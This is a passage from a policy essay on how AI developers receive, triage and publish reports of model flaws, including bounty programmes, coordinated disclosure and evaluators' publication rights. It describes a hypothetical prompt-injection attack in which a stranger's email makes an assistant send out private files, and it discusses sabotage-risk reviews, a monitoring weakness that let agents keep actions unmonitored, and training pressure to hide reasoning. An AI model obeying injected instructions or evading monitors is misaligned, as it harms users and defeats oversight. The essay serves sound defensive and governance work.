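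**Review after a ban.** The other proposal is a fair appeal, open to anyone. Its value depends on how often the filter is wrong, and even an accurate filter can ban mostly innocent people when criminals are rare. Suppose 100,000 accounts ask for help with security work in a month, 200 of them belonging to criminals. A filter that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 180 criminals and 998 innocent people.

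| | Criminals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts asking for security help | 200 | 99,800 |
| Accounts the filter flags | 180 | 998 |
| Accounts reviewers restore on appeal | 18 | 898 |

About 85% of the flagged accounts belong to innocent users. If all of them appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take about 390 hours, or roughly a week's work for ten people. If the reviewers restore nine in ten of the innocent users and one in ten of the criminals, 898 innocent users and 18 criminals will regain access.

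Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the 18 could do. If the account only lets them generate insults, the developer should accept the risk. If it lets them write software that shuts down hospitals, one mistake could outweigh the benefit to all 898. Review after a ban therefore suits tests for bias, abuse and bad advice, where a wrong decision does limited harm. Vetting in advance makes more sense for tests involving advanced hacking and biological weapons.

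OpenAI's current appeals process is hard to judge. CafeF relays one user's complaint that OpenAI rejected an appeal within an hour with a form letter. Another user, replying to log4j's post, described getting an account back after several appeals. Nobody has verified either story. OpenAI could show whether its reviews are careful by publishing how many appeals it receives, how many succeed and how long they take.

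A researcher could also register a test before starting it, a step Longpre and colleagues outlined as part of an appeals process. The registration would name the account, the kinds of harm under study and the dates. If the filter later flagged the account, a reviewer could compare the requests with the plan before deciding whether to close it. A registered study of religious abuse, for example, would explain hateful prompts but not questions about how to break into a bank. A criminal could register too, but would have to leave a record linking a name to the requests, which ScopeCreep's developers took steps to avoid.

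## Receiving and judging a reported flaw

A researcher who has found a flaw still has to convince the developer that it is real and worth repairing. Developers sort incoming reports by validity and severity, a process called triage. Software companies developed their triage for flaws that usually behave the same way each time and disappear once an engineer corrects the code. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, many AI flaws appear only some of the time, and there may be no patch for them. The harm also depends on who is using the model and for what, and an attack on one developer's model may work on several others.

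Suppose an uninvited researcher finds that an email from a stranger can make a developer's AI assistant send the stranger a private file. The attack works in six of her 200 attempts. Her report then goes through seven steps, any of which can damage her relationship with the developer.

| Step | What makes the reporter hostile | What makes the team dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | No address to write to, or only an automatic reply | Text that looks machine-written |
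| Reproduction | "Not reproducible", with no word on what the team tried | No model version, transcript or count of attempts |
| Scope | A rule quoted without a reason | A label such as "jailbreak", with no account of who could be harmed |
| Severity | A low rating that also lowers the reward | Yet another report marked "critical" |
| Repair | Months of silence, or a filter that blocks only her wording | A demand for a repair that nobody knows how to make |
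| Reply | A form letter | Daily messages and threats to publish |
| Reward | A sum the developer sets and doesn't explain | A demand for money before the details |

### Finding someone to tell

Many AI companies give outside researchers no channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

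Policies that mentioned AI flaws were also about twice as likely to include a commitment on response times (65% versus 31%). But a company may do more than its written policy requires. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed AI flaws even though its policy did not mention them. The study could not cover private bounty programmes because only invited researchers can read their rules.

A researcher who finds one reporting channel may find several, each with different questions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

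The first person to read a report may not work for the developer. OpenAI receives security reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and Anthropic through HackerOne. These platforms' reviewers can remove spam before it reaches the developer's engineers, but they may not be able to see the developer's logs or ask the people who trained the model.

### The flood of bad reports

Reviewers have good reason to be wary of reports from strangers. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the bug bounty for its open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Intel also suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but it has not confirmed the reason, according to Tom's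 Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

Bounty platforms say the number of reports they receive has risen steeply. HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025.

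These totals include valid reports, which also take time. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, after it began using an advanced AI model to look for them, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. A team with that many real flaws to fix has less patience for doubtful reports.

Daniel Stenberg, who created the free data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after nearly seven years. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he described the mental toll of disproving worthless reports and complained that reporters twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability. He had tried gentler remedies first. According to LWN, when he required reporters to declare their use of AI, they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day,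 and public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but didn't end them.

A ban on AI would also have deprived curl of some real repairs. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Whether the reporter checked the finding is therefore a better test of a report than how they wrote it.

Companies have responded with limits that also affect honest reporters. Apple capped open reports in its bounty, raising concern that credible ones would be delayed (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). HackerOne now checks reporters' identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. The team behind Firedancer, a piece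 of cryptocurrency software, makes reporters destroy a digital token for each report they want considered for a reward. Reporters lose the token even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

Identity checks exclude researchers who need a pseudonym, and fees are hardest on students. A deposit that the company returns for any report made with reasonable care, including a duplicate, would discourage spam with less burden on honest reporters. Most of these programmes handle ordinary software, so the figures don't show how many bad reports concern AI models. Bad reports about AI models may be harder to disprove, because a reviewer can check a claim about code by reading the code, but a screenshot of a chatbot's answer doesn't show how often the chatbot gives that answer or what came before it in the conversation.

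### Reproducing a 3% attack

The researcher's attack succeeded in six of 200 attempts, a rate of 3%. An engineer at the company tries it 20 times and never sees the assistant send the file. If the true rate is 3%, each attempt has a 97% chance of failing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so an engineer who makes 20 attempts will miss a real flaw of this kind more often than not.

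| Attempts by the engineer | Chance of no success if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

What the engineer should conclude from the failed attempts also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that the flaw was real and appeared in 3% of attempts, and a 50% chance that it did not exist. After 20 failures, the chance that it is real falls to about 35%, and after 100 it falls to under 5%. But if experience with bad reports had led the engineer to start at 10%, the same 20 failures would lower the chance to about 6%, and closing the report would seem reasonable. Many bad reports can therefore lead an engineer to dismiss a good one, even when the test revealed little.

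The 3% figure is uncertain. With six successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the chance of 20 failures in a row could be from 27% to 75%. The calculation also assumes that the engineer and the researcher tested the same system. If the developer had updated the model between their tests, or the researcher used a phone app and the engineer used the API, even 200 failures might be little evidence against her finding.

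A report on a flaw of this kind should therefore contain:

- the number of attempts and successes, with the failures included;
- the model, its version, the product she used, the date and the country;
- the exact inputs, any earlier conversation and relevant account settings;
- what she counted as a success, such as the file arriving in the stranger's inbox;
- full records of the successes and of some failures;
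- who could be harmed and what an attacker would need;
- whether she has published the flaw or plans to.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports need to include the version, the means of access and the location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Only two of the 12 systems included a question about publication, although the people who receive reports consider it critical for deciding which ones to handle first.

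OpenAI (2026) sets a much higher bar than 3%: its safety bounty accepts reports that a stranger's text can hijack a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Engineers can check such reports quickly, because an attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. The government testers' attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been borderline.

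But the danger of an attack also depends on how many times an attacker can try it. An attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 users of the assistant in the example could expect to get about 300 files. OpenAI could keep the threshold for reports without good records, and accept lower success rates when the reporter has documented enough attempts and an attacker could easily repeat the attack.

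### Deciding what is in scope

Companies are much more willing to accept flaws that break a familiar security rule than flaws that consist of bad output. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies that mentioned AI flaws put each type in or out of scope. Two people independently coded a sample of the text and agreed closely. In the table, prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads, and a hallucination is a false statement a model makes up.

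| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable harm as a reason for excluding flaws, and seven said that the reported attack was expected model behaviour. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce, four cited low risk and two said that patching was impossible. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That argument is fair when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much weaker when the chatbot helps the user harm somebody else.

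A company may accept or reject the same flaw depending on what the reporter calls it. The researcher in the example could call her finding "prompt injection", which four policies exclude, or "a stranger can obtain a user's private files", which hardly any company would reject. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, complains that some reviewers treat all reports that mention "prompt injection" as duplicates, although the flaws differ and need different repairs. He advises reporters to name the actual bug. This would also help honest reviewers, who may have only a few minutes for each report.

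The narrow scope excludes many public complaints. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. The database depends heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of such incidents. A company needs somewhere to send these reports, even if it doesn't pay for every offensive answer. Eight of the companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed people reporting AI problems to a separate form or address that offered no reward.

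### Two reports that OpenAI's programme closed

The security firm PromptArmor reported that a page where developers view logs on OpenAI's platform could leak data. The report was closed as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. PromptArmor then published its account, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began working on a fix. According to an update in PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, OpenAI had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd had handled it.

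That explanation partly clears OpenAI of ignoring the warning, but OpenAI chose who would read the reports it received. The explanation is known only through PromptArmor, and Bugcrowd's reasons for the decision are not public. The outcome gives other researchers a reason to publish early, since publishing an article worked after four follow-ups had failed. OpenAI could reduce that incentive by having one of its own engineers review any report whose author disputes the closure.

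During ordinary use of ChatGPT, Adam Uzonyi received what he took to be another person's medical records. His case depended on whether ChatGPT had revealed real information or invented it. In *URGENT* (2026), Uzonyi recounts that a reviewer closed his first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. His next submission was marked a duplicate, so he filed a third with "URGENT" and "CRITICAL DATA BREACH" in the title.

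The programme later reopened the case after a wider internal review confirmed an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It gave the flaw its highest priority rating and paid Uzonyi $2,000. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but it did not confirm that the text belonged to another user or contained personal information. In his write-up, Uzonyi claims in one place that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic and writes in another that it did not. The public record therefore shows that there was a fault, but not that it exposed a real patient's information.

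The first reviewer's decision is understandable, because a model can make up convincing medical records and the reviewer could not reproduce the output. Uzonyi's title may also have misled people, since it mentioned prompt injection and he later acknowledged that the case involved none. Even if the reviewer had reproduced the output, only a comparison with the company's own records could have shown whose data it was.

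Uzonyi proposes that before the company closes any report that a chatbot revealed another person's data, someone with access to the logs should check it. Chatbots invent personal details so often that checking every such report might overwhelm a small team. He suggests treating specific, consistent details, such as identifiers and dates, as a trigger for the check, and checking only reports that contain them would reduce the work.

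### Severity and repair

The severity of an AI flaw depends on what the model can access and how it is used. The attack in the example is far more serious if the assistant can read a law firm's case files than if it can read only a user's recipes. A false answer about a drug's dose could kill a patient but would do little harm in a novel. A developer often doesn't know how each customer uses a model, and a researcher knows even less. Academics consulted for *FLARE-AI* added that a severity rating should separate harm to an individual from harm to society. A mild political bias, for instance, may hardly affect any one reader but could matter across millions of conversations.

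Reporters can help by describing the conditions under which the harm occurs instead of choosing the highest rating, and developers can help by publishing their severity scales. Piao and colleagues found four companies with AI-specific severity ratings, including Microsoft, whose table covers common types of flaw. With a published scale, the researcher and the reviewer can argue about a particular condition, such as whether the victim has to click anything, rather than about whether the flaw is "critical".

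mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that prompt injection cannot be fixed, and that blocking one prompt gives users only an illusion of security because somebody finds another, often on the same day. On this view, private reports of individual prompts achieve little. Thacker treats prompt injection as a way of delivering an attack, and considers the bug to be whatever the attack then manages to do. Miessler, in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), replies that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability, and that some vulnerabilities have no patch.

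Thacker's distinction is the most useful for the team making the repair. Engineers may be unable to guarantee that the model never obeys instructions in a stranger's email, but they can make the assistant ask the user before it sends a file to a new address. Similarly, OpenAI's safety bounty may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rule favours reporters who look beyond the model to the product around it. It also excludes harms that no single change would fix, such as a tendency to encourage a suicidal user, and those need research staff rather than a bounty.

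Checking a repair takes more work than checking the report. If the engineers rerun the researcher's test 200 times without a success, they can be fairly confident that the success rate has fallen from 3%. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.5%, they would need about 600 attempts without a success. They should also try reworded versions of the email, because those 600 attempts cover only the original wording. If the researcher is willing to do some of this testing, she will be less likely to complain later that the developer blocked only her example.

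### Reply and reward

Piao and colleagues review earlier studies of bug hunters, which found recurring complaints about slow responses, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback. A useful reply can be short. In the example, the engineer could write: "We tried this 20 times on the current version and it never worked. At the rate you report, we would expect that result about half the time, so we will try another 80." The researcher would learn that somebody had understood her report, and she could say so if the engineer had tested the wrong version. A reply that rejects the report should name the rule it relies on and the evidence that would reopen the case.

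Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws mostly use their existing reward scales. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty treated them like any other vulnerability, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for reports that describe serious, consistently reproducible flaws and recommend clear remedies, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI decides the amount. Asking for remedies saves engineers time if the reporter understands the product, but it could also attract suggestions from AI tools that look plausible and may not work. TechRadar reported that when researchers at the security company 1Password tested AI-written patches for ordinary software, about half left at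 least one route of attack open.

OpenAI pays more for a particular kind of jailbreak, under stricter terms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered vetted applicants $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered the same top prize for ten questions, plus $10,000 for the first team to answer them all with several prompts. Under the 2026 terms, the only other awards are smaller ones for partial success, given at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI promises nothing to a second team that answers all five questions, so a researcher could spend weeks on a successful attack and earn nothing because someone else submitted one first.

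The 2026 terms also place all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy about the prompts and outputs is easy to justify, since a working jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. The reason for covering all communications, including an email about a late payment, is less clear. If a participant thinks OpenAI has wrongly refused a prize, the agreement may prevent them from showing anyone their correspondence with the company.

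Confidentiality rules may help explain why few quarrels over payments for AI flaws are documented. Uzonyi received $2,000 for a flaw with the highest priority rating, and at the time OpenAI allowed him to say publicly only that he had submitted a report and received an award. A reward that looks low may be justified, for example because the flaw almost never occurs. A developer could prevent some quarrels by publishing a range for each level of severity, explaining any deduction and letting a second reviewer look at disputed amounts. Its confidentiality agreement could cover the attack but leave participants free to discuss how their claim was handled.

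### One flaw, several developers

If the attack in the example works on one company's assistant, it may also work on others. The researcher can't easily tell which companies are affected, and testing them all might break several companies' usage terms. A company that receives her report has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other. For example, OpenAI fixed a weakness to a training-data attack, and Google later released models with the same weakness.

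In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a common system for such cases in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to a summary by two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the proposal has four parts:

- **A standard flaw report.** It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. For bad outputs, it should also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.
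- **Rules for researchers.** A checklist sets out good-faith testing and responsible reporting. In return, developers publish their own rules and offer a safe harbour to anyone who keeps to them.
- **Bounties for AI flaws.** Developers extend their programmes beyond security to safety and trustworthiness, and let reporters stay anonymous while they discuss the repair.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** It passes each report to every affected company, from suppliers of data to makers of apps, and sets suitable waiting periods for sensitive flaws.

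The request for frequencies directly addresses the problem of the 3% attack. The coordination centre is the most ambitious part, because it would need funding and the trust of competing companies. It would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal. The CERT Coordination Center has managed similar risks in ordinary software for decades, which suggests that an AI centre could too.

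Developers and researchers have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI's March 2026 bounty extends to safety, though it mostly excludes jailbreaks, and HackerOne has published its standard safe harbour for AI research. Longpre and several of his co-authors built FLARE-AI, a free website that produces a standard report. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and reporters see only those that apply to their case. If a reporter indicates that the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site instead directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The site stores no reports by default, which limits what a thief could take.

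The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people who filed reports using early versions were describing real flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the CERT Coordination Center, among the possible recipients of reports.

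The site is meant to send one report to everyone affected, but when it opened in July 2026 it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that a researcher might otherwise need a day or more to fill in the forms for a dozen organisations. Whether the new form leads to more reports or faster repairs is still unknown, and they list both questions as future work. The United States had no central government database of AI incidents when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described calls for one.

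Automatic delivery could also add to the number of bad reports that triage teams receive, since one bad report would reach a dozen teams at once. A coordination centre could test each report before passing it on, so that one team makes the 100 attempts needed to test an attack that succeeds 3% of the time and the other developers receive the result. FLARE-AI forwards what the reporter wrote, so for now each recipient has to check the report, or a coordinator such as CERT does if the reporter chooses to send it there.

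## Deciding what is published, and when

After an evaluation, the evaluator and the developer may disagree about what to make public. The developer may have the power to delay the report, remove passages from it or block its publication. A contract can grant all three powers through a phrase such as "review before publication", which an evaluator might accept in the belief that it only allows a check for factual errors.

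| Power | Legitimate reason | How a developer could abuse it | A clause that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Engineers need time to repair a flaw, and staff need time to correct factual errors | Holding a critical report until after a launch, or asking for one extension after another | The evaluator may publish after a fixed number of days, whether or not the developer has replied or finished a repair |
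| Remove passages | Some details would help attackers or competitors, or expose customers | Calling embarrassing evidence confidential | The developer marks each cut and gives a reason, and the evaluator may say how the cut affects its conclusions |
| Forbid | The whole text would be dangerous, or an untried evaluator may have misunderstood the system | Suppressing an unwelcome conclusion | The developer may refuse only on listed grounds, and the evaluator may announce the refusal |

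A power to delay publication or remove passages can become a power to block publication entirely. A six-month delay may amount to a ban if the company has replaced the model by then. A wide definition of confidentiality can have the same effect. Reuters saw a contract under which a developer can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Such a clause might only let the developer remove passages, but if "confidential" includes the tester's own work, as it does in the contract excerpts OpenAI published, the tester needs consent to publish anything.

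### Fixed waiting periods

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, which is the best-known deadline in software security. If a vendor finishes in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. A vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details secret.

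Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. By Project Zero's count, in 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported, down from about 80 in 2018, and only one fix that year missed both the deadline and the grace period. Other researchers may get slower results, because few have Google's reputation or can be as sure that vendors will listen.

The most direct evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from the CERT Coordination Center with data from SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and estimated that a vendor's chance of releasing a repair at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times once a flaw became public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors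 were slower when someone other than CERT had published the flaw, which suggests that the publisher's reputation matters.

To illustrate an effect of this size, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a fix on any given day while a flaw is secret, and a 2.5% chance once it is public. Half of the secret flaws would then have a fix within about 69 days, and half of the public ones within about 27. By day 90, 60% of the secret flaws and 90% of the public ones would have a fix.

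The study was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways the data did not record. It also measured the effect of actual publication, while a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. Still, the result agrees with the history of Bugtraq and with Project Zero's figures.

Publication can also help attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers. They found that attacks on a published flaw gradually increased, and that a patch reduced them. But when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks spiked before declining. A likely reason is that attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't installed it.

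Developers of hosted AI models have an advantage here because they can update a product such as ChatGPT for every user at once. The developer of a downloadable model such as gpt-oss can't change the copies people already have.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

A publication deadline puts pressure on a developer that could fix a flaw but would rather not pay for the work. If no reliable fix exists, the deadline may pass without one, and publication would then give attackers a working method against a system that is no safer than before. Waiting indefinitely would be no better, because users would go on trusting the product with their files and the developer could call any flaw it disliked unfixable.

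The solution is to set different publication dates for different parts of the finding. In the earlier example, an email makes an AI assistant send a stranger a private file in about 3% of attempts. The usual 90 days is a reasonable deadline for a partial repair, such as making the assistant ask before it sends a file. If the developer misses that deadline, the researcher could publish the success rate and advise users to disconnect their files from the assistant, but withhold the email's wording.

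Users can act on such a warning without knowing the exact attack. The researcher could withhold the attack's wording for further periods of 90 days, but only while the developer shows it is still working on the problem. She would have more reason to keep the wording secret permanently if the attack made a model produce instructions for a biological weapon, particularly if people can download that model. Other developers should still receive the details privately.

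A report on a company's safety practices needs a different timetable, because it may contain no flaw to repair. It is usually most useful if published before the decision it could affect. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR published its review of the company's sabotage risk report on 12 March, five weeks too late to influence the launch. The delay did give METR more evidence. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says METR would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator could publish a short provisional judgement before launch and the full review later.

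Checking for errors need not take long. METR sent companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report one week before publication, explicitly as a notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information at their suggestion.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Anthropic has tried to solve this by showing METR the hidden text and letting METR comment on it publicly.

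The arrangement began with Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage its work or escape its control. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the complete report alongside the version it planned to publish, and an unredacted draft of its own internal review. It asked METR to comment on four things:

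- the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that nothing had been removed elsewhere without notice. METR agreed that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse the models.

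Anthropic's case rested partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, but the evidence for this was redacted. The published report included one improvement at METR's suggestion. It disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. The report withheld the number, but readers learned what kind of evidence it was and that an outsider had seen it. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

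The 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report covered five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought disclosing any of them would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it said that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. It added that the public safety label should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

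This kind of comment is useful because it is specific. If METR had approved all five passages without reservation, readers would have had less reason to think it had examined each one.

But METR could comment only on text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers persuaded METR to soften or drop its objections. METR marked these places in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the answers in its report. A company that wanted to avoid criticism of its redactions could leave the sensitive material out of the first draft, so that no redaction would be visible.

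The next review shows that a report with no redactions can still omit important information. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR received the questions privately. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR disclosed that the lowest likelihood employees could choose on the most important question was "less than 50%". METR judged the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds.

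### Vetoes that Anthropic did not use

METR published that criticism while Anthropic still had a general right to veto its reviews. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked all three texts before publication. It changed nothing in the 2025 review and made no redactions in the one from May 2026. In the text between those two, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR said the missing information was not important to any of its major conclusions.

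This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence of what it would do with an alarming report. In all three reviews METR agreed that the risk was low or very low, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to let METR publish the opposite conclusion. METR said in both 2026 reviews that it wanted future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions.

Negotiation over drafts can also change what readers see. METR's draft of the 2025 review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic had improved its report, which is what a review should achieve. But someone who reads only the final versions may think the company's original reasoning was better than it was. For the 2026 reviews, METR kept the earlier version as a separate document and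 listed what it had removed. Other evaluators could do the same with little effort.

Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that it was carrying them out. This makes a veto harder to hide, because people would ask what had happened to a review they knew about. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered several companies, METR instead offered participants a "silent exit" option as part of its effort to keep good working relationships. This may persuade nervous companies to join, but if companies can leave without readers finding out, those that remain may look safer than the industry as a whole.

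### A review and an independent assessment

Publication rights matter even more when an evaluator makes its own assessment. In these reviews, Anthropic chose which risks to discuss, presented its evidence and made an argument, while METR looked for weaknesses and had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the questions, collects its own evidence and makes its own argument. METR's November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was closer to an independent assessment.

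A reviewer can still find things the company did not know. In 2025 METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not taught the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR published the list and described this episode, but could not publish the company's answers. It also tried to check those answers by interviewing staff privately, but had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication.

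Evaluators need firmer publication rights for independent assessments than for reviews of a developer's own report. If a developer suppresses a review, the public still has the report and may notice that the promised criticism is missing, but it may never learn that a suppressed assessment took place.

### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ties publication rights to the access tiers it announced in October 2026. OpenAI has agreed to different terms for different projects. The terms in the table come from Reuters, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and Apollo's statement as Mowshowitz quotes it.

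| Arrangement | Does the company approve the report? | What it may remove | What the evaluator may say about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anything, since it approves the text | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Passages covered by its redaction rules | May dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | May dispute them publicly without revealing the hidden text |
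| OpenAI's monitoring exercise, July–August 2026 (METR and Redwood) | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Could not disclose the cuts on their own |
| OpenAI's embedded assessment (Apollo) | Apollo's statement mentions no approval of the whole text | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | May explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

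OpenAI's terms for Apollo are a clear improvement on its terms for METR and Redwood in the summer. The two groups gave the company a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring system, but the public got a summary, ten weeks after the exercise ended. One weakness let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, so OpenAI had good reason to want repairs before publication. It had less reason to stop the evaluators from saying whether it had cut anything, because that would not help an attacker. The evaluators told Reuters they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

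SecureBio's position is much weaker than METR's. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and firmer publication rights after its current review, and told Reuters that it wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. New evaluators may well misread their results, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on drafts or publishing replies, without the power to block reports. The prospect of promotion to a higher tier also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the conditions for promotion and excluding the tone of an evaluator's conclusions from them.

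### One finding under both sets of rules

A hypothetical finding shows where the terms differ. An evaluator plants 200 sabotage attempts in a company's records, and the company's monitor misses 70 of them. The evaluator traces 60 of the 70 to a new feature of the model's architecture, which an engineer had mentioned in conversation. The engineer adds that managers had known about the problem since June. The company wants to hide the feature from competitors and would also prefer not to discuss how long managers had known about the problem.

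| Part of the finding | Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic, top tier | OpenAI, Apollo's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed 70 of 200 attempts | Needs approval | The evaluator can publish it | The evaluator can publish it, unless OpenAI shows that the figures are confidential |
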